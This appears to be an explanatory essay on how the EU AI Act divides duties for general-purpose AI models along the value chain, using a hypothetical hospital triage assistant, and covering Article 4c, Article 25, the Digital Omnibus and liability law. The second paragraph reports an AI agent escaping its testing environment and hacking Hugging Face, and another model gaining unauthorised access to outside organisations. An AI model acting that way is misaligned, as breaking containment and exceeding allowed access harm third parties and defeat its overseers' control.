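The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. People can now report problems to the regulator, but the law still does not require developers to run the kind of channel the institute proposed. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler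 leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and how they responded to outside safety recommendations.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have raised the question of how early in a model's development the Act applies. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the office has no authority in these cases, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Act does not cover part of the period that the institute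 most wanted regulators to see.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, with support from two members of the Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. In July the AI Office had 38 people in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team, according to Soares, and the Commission had asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

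## Who should answer for harm along the value chain

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on the companies that develop models, but most people encounter a model inside a product that another company sells. Suppose a company with 12 employees builds a triage assistant on a large developer's model, and a hospital's emergency department uses it to rank waiting patients by urgency. The assistant ranks a woman who is having a heart attack as non-urgent, and she waits for hours. The developer, the small company and the hospital form a value chain, and any of them might have to answer for the delay.

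Engler and Renda (2022) criticised the Commission's original proposal for assuming a much simpler chain, in which one company puts a system on the market and answers for it. They described seven arrangements found in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted responsibility to go to whoever can control the risk, and two papers that it published in 2023 develop the idea. In February, Küspert and colleagues argued that legislators had to understand the value chain before they could give each duty to the "best equipped actor". In June, Brown drew on the seven arrangements and offered regulators four principles for dividing responsibility:

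- transparency: what information each company can give the others;
- incentives: who has the most reason to deal with a risk, and how regulators can strengthen that reason;
- efficacy: who can deal with the risk most effectively;
- accountability: what companies can settle by contract, and where contracts fail.

Efficacy is the closest of these to the institute's principle, but it is hard to apply because the company that can most easily notice a fault may be unable to fix it. Suppose the model learned about heart attacks mostly from descriptions of male patients. The developer could have corrected this by changing the training data. The small company could have discovered the fault by testing the assistant on old records of female patients, but it could only have added a safeguard or delayed the launch. A nurse who checked the ranking might have caught the error that night.

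All three could have prevented this delay, but only the developer could have kept the fault out of every other product built on the model. Brown therefore thought it might be more efficient for the developer to deal with bias when many companies use the same model. The answer depends on the cause, because the developer could have done little if the small company had set the threshold for "urgent" too high, or if the hospital had used an assistant designed for adults on children.

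Brown also cites a 1916 New York case, *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which the court held that Buick should have tested the parts of a car before selling it, because neither the buyer nor the dealer could. The comparison partly works against the institute, because Buick had bought the defective wheel from another manufacturer and so was more like the small company than the model developer. But Buick could have found the defect with what the court called "ordinary and simple tests", and no such test reveals everything a foundation model might get wrong.

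### API access and downloadable weights

The way a developer releases a model determines how much it controls afterwards. If the developer offers the model through an API, the small company sends each patient's details to the developer's servers and gets a ranking back. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the small company can run its own copy.

| | API | Downloadable weights |
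|---|---|---|
| Who can see misuse? | The developer, from its logs, as well as the small company and the hospital | The small company and the hospital |
| Who can correct the model? | The developer, for all customers at once | The small company, for its own copy |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer, by cutting off access | Nobody can recall every copy, though the small company can stop selling the assistant |

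Even with an API, the developer sees only part of what happens. It could learn from its logs that a customer is ranking patients, but not that a patient collapsed in the waiting room. Brown therefore wanted companies to report faults up the chain and developers to tell companies further down about changes. He also cited research recommending that companies save time-stamped versions of their systems, so that investigators can examine the version that caused the harm.

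Downloadable weights give the small company more control in principle, because it can examine the model directly, retrain it and decide when to update it. But this takes computing power and specialists, and a company with 12 employees may have neither. The developer can forbid certain uses in its licence, though Brown doubted how well such terms would work.

Brown concluded that developers should have more responsibility the more control they keep. Under this rule alone, a developer could reduce its responsibility by publishing a model's weights and leaving others to deal with the consequences. Küspert and colleagues avoided this problem by proposing the same design, quality and reliability requirements for every model, however the developer releases it, though the methods of compliance and enforcement would differ.

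The two positions are compatible if the law considers who had control when a fault arose. The developer in the hospital example chose its training data before release, so it had full control over that fault however it released the model. Its control over later monitoring and correction depends on the release method. The institute's trilogue briefing mostly followed this division, limiting only the complaint channel to developers that offer their models through an API.

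### The dispute over Article 4c

The Council's negotiating position would have given providers a way to avoid most of these duties. Under its Article 4b, general-purpose AI systems that might have high-risk uses would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission would adapt to them within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Their providers would also have had to give information to companies building high-risk products on them. Article 4c exempted a provider from all of this if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in its instructions or accompanying information.

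In its trilogue briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute called this a dangerous loophole that appeared to let developers shed responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer". The institute addressed only the first paragraph of Article 4c. The next two paragraphs, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), set conditions. A provider had to exclude high-risk uses "in good faith", and the exclusion was not justified if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard about misuse had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent further misuse.

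The charge was therefore too strong. Suppose a developer's terms forbid medical uses, but the developer knows that dozens of its customers are medical start-ups. It has good reason to expect misuse, so its disclaimer fails. A developer with hundreds of apps running on its model would often be in a similar position.

Still, the conditions would have been hard to enforce. Each developer would have judged its own good faith first, and a regulator might have challenged that judgement only after someone was harmed. A developer that never checked its logs would have detected little misuse, and one that had published its weights could have done almost nothing to stop the misuse it heard about. While the exclusion stood, the small company would also have had no right under Article 4b to the information it needed. A disclaimer would have left the developer responsible but made that responsibility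 much harder to establish.

Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, wanted to make the exclusion easier to use by requiring providers to exclude only "reasonably foreseeable" high-risk uses. The institute had used almost the same phrase earlier that year, but to make providers answer for uses they had not named.

The main argument for an exclusion is that only the deployer knows how people will use a system. The model's developer cannot know how many nurses are on duty or whether they check the rankings. BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, warned that broad regulation of general-purpose AI would cut Europe off from systems that use it in high-risk areas. But if everyone obeyed an exclusion, the effect would be similar, because the small company could not use the model for triage.

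Brown accepted that some duties must stay with deployers, because developers cannot anticipate every customer's circumstances. He cited an open letter in which civil society groups assigned human oversight and extra accuracy testing to the companies deploying a system. Developers' limited knowledge of their customers is a good reason to make the hospital supervise its assistant, but not to excuse the developer from checking its training data.

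The institute's briefing supports its argument about the burden on smaller firms by citing a civil society statement and the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies. In theory, a small company could protect itself by contract, but Brown pointed out that small customers often cannot negotiate terms with large suppliers. The argument holds for companies that build on other people's models, but a small company that develops its own would face the developer's duties itself.

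### What the final Act requires

The final Act has no Article 4c, but an initial provider can still limit its duties by excluding high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's high-risk list, so the small company would take on the provider's duties if it turned a general chatbot into its triage assistant. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would have to help the small company comply. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider escapes this duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

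Unlike Article 4c, this exclusion has no good-faith condition and no duty to act on misuse. It also relieves the developer of much less, because the developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55 apply with or without it.

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets Article 25 as ensuring that accountability follows control. In the hospital example, however, the small company answers for the whole triage system because it chose to use the model for triage, even if only the developer can change the model.

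The small company would probably not also become the model's provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company can become the provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, far more than a small company would normally need to adapt a model to triage.

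Article 53 gives the small company some of what Article 4c might have denied it. The developer must provide documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations and helps companies building on it to comply with the Act. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data. That information might prompt the small company to test for differences between men and women, but it need not include how well the model recognises heart attacks in either. A developer covered by the open-source exemption would not have to provide this documentation.

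During the 2023 negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed a rule for general-purpose systems that deployers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. Providers of these systems would have had to state the possible high-risk uses in the instructions. The final Act contains no such rule.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules, also changed Article 25. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An initial provider that has to cooperate must now supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

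The Omnibus also broadened the exclusion. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, mentioned only "the obligation to hand over the documentation", so one could argue that the provider still had to help in other ways. The new wording also expressly covers the obligation to cooperate.

A separate change may matter more to the small company. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amended text lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide. This clause has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk use, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. But the clause may be hard to apply to published weights, because a developer often does not know who has downloaded them.

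These duties are part of the high-risk rules, so the small company cannot rely on them until December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### From prevention to compensation

Under the AI Act, a regulator could fine the companies involved, but the person harmed would receive none of the money. On its *Ada in Europe* page, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes the Act as preventive and the proposed AI Liability Directive as compensatory. Liability law offered another way to make companies further up the chain pay for harm. After the December 2023 deal on the Act, the institute called the allocation of liability along the supply chain the "next big question" for policymakers. It had already commissioned an expert opinion on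 the subject from Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor.

The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. In a negligence claim, the patient would normally have to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused her injury, but the companies would hold most of the evidence. The directive would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did.

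The directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. A negligence claim against the hospital therefore still depends on national law.

The patient may have a better claim against the companies under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. She would not have to prove negligence, but she would have to show that the assistant was defective and caused her injury. If the model made the assistant defective, she could claim against the model's developer as well as the small company. Neither could exclude its liability to her by contract, so a disclaimer that worked under Article 25 would not defeat this claim. But the directive does not cover free and open-source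 software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the small company had built its assistant on a model released that way, it would be liable for the defect and the model's developer would not.
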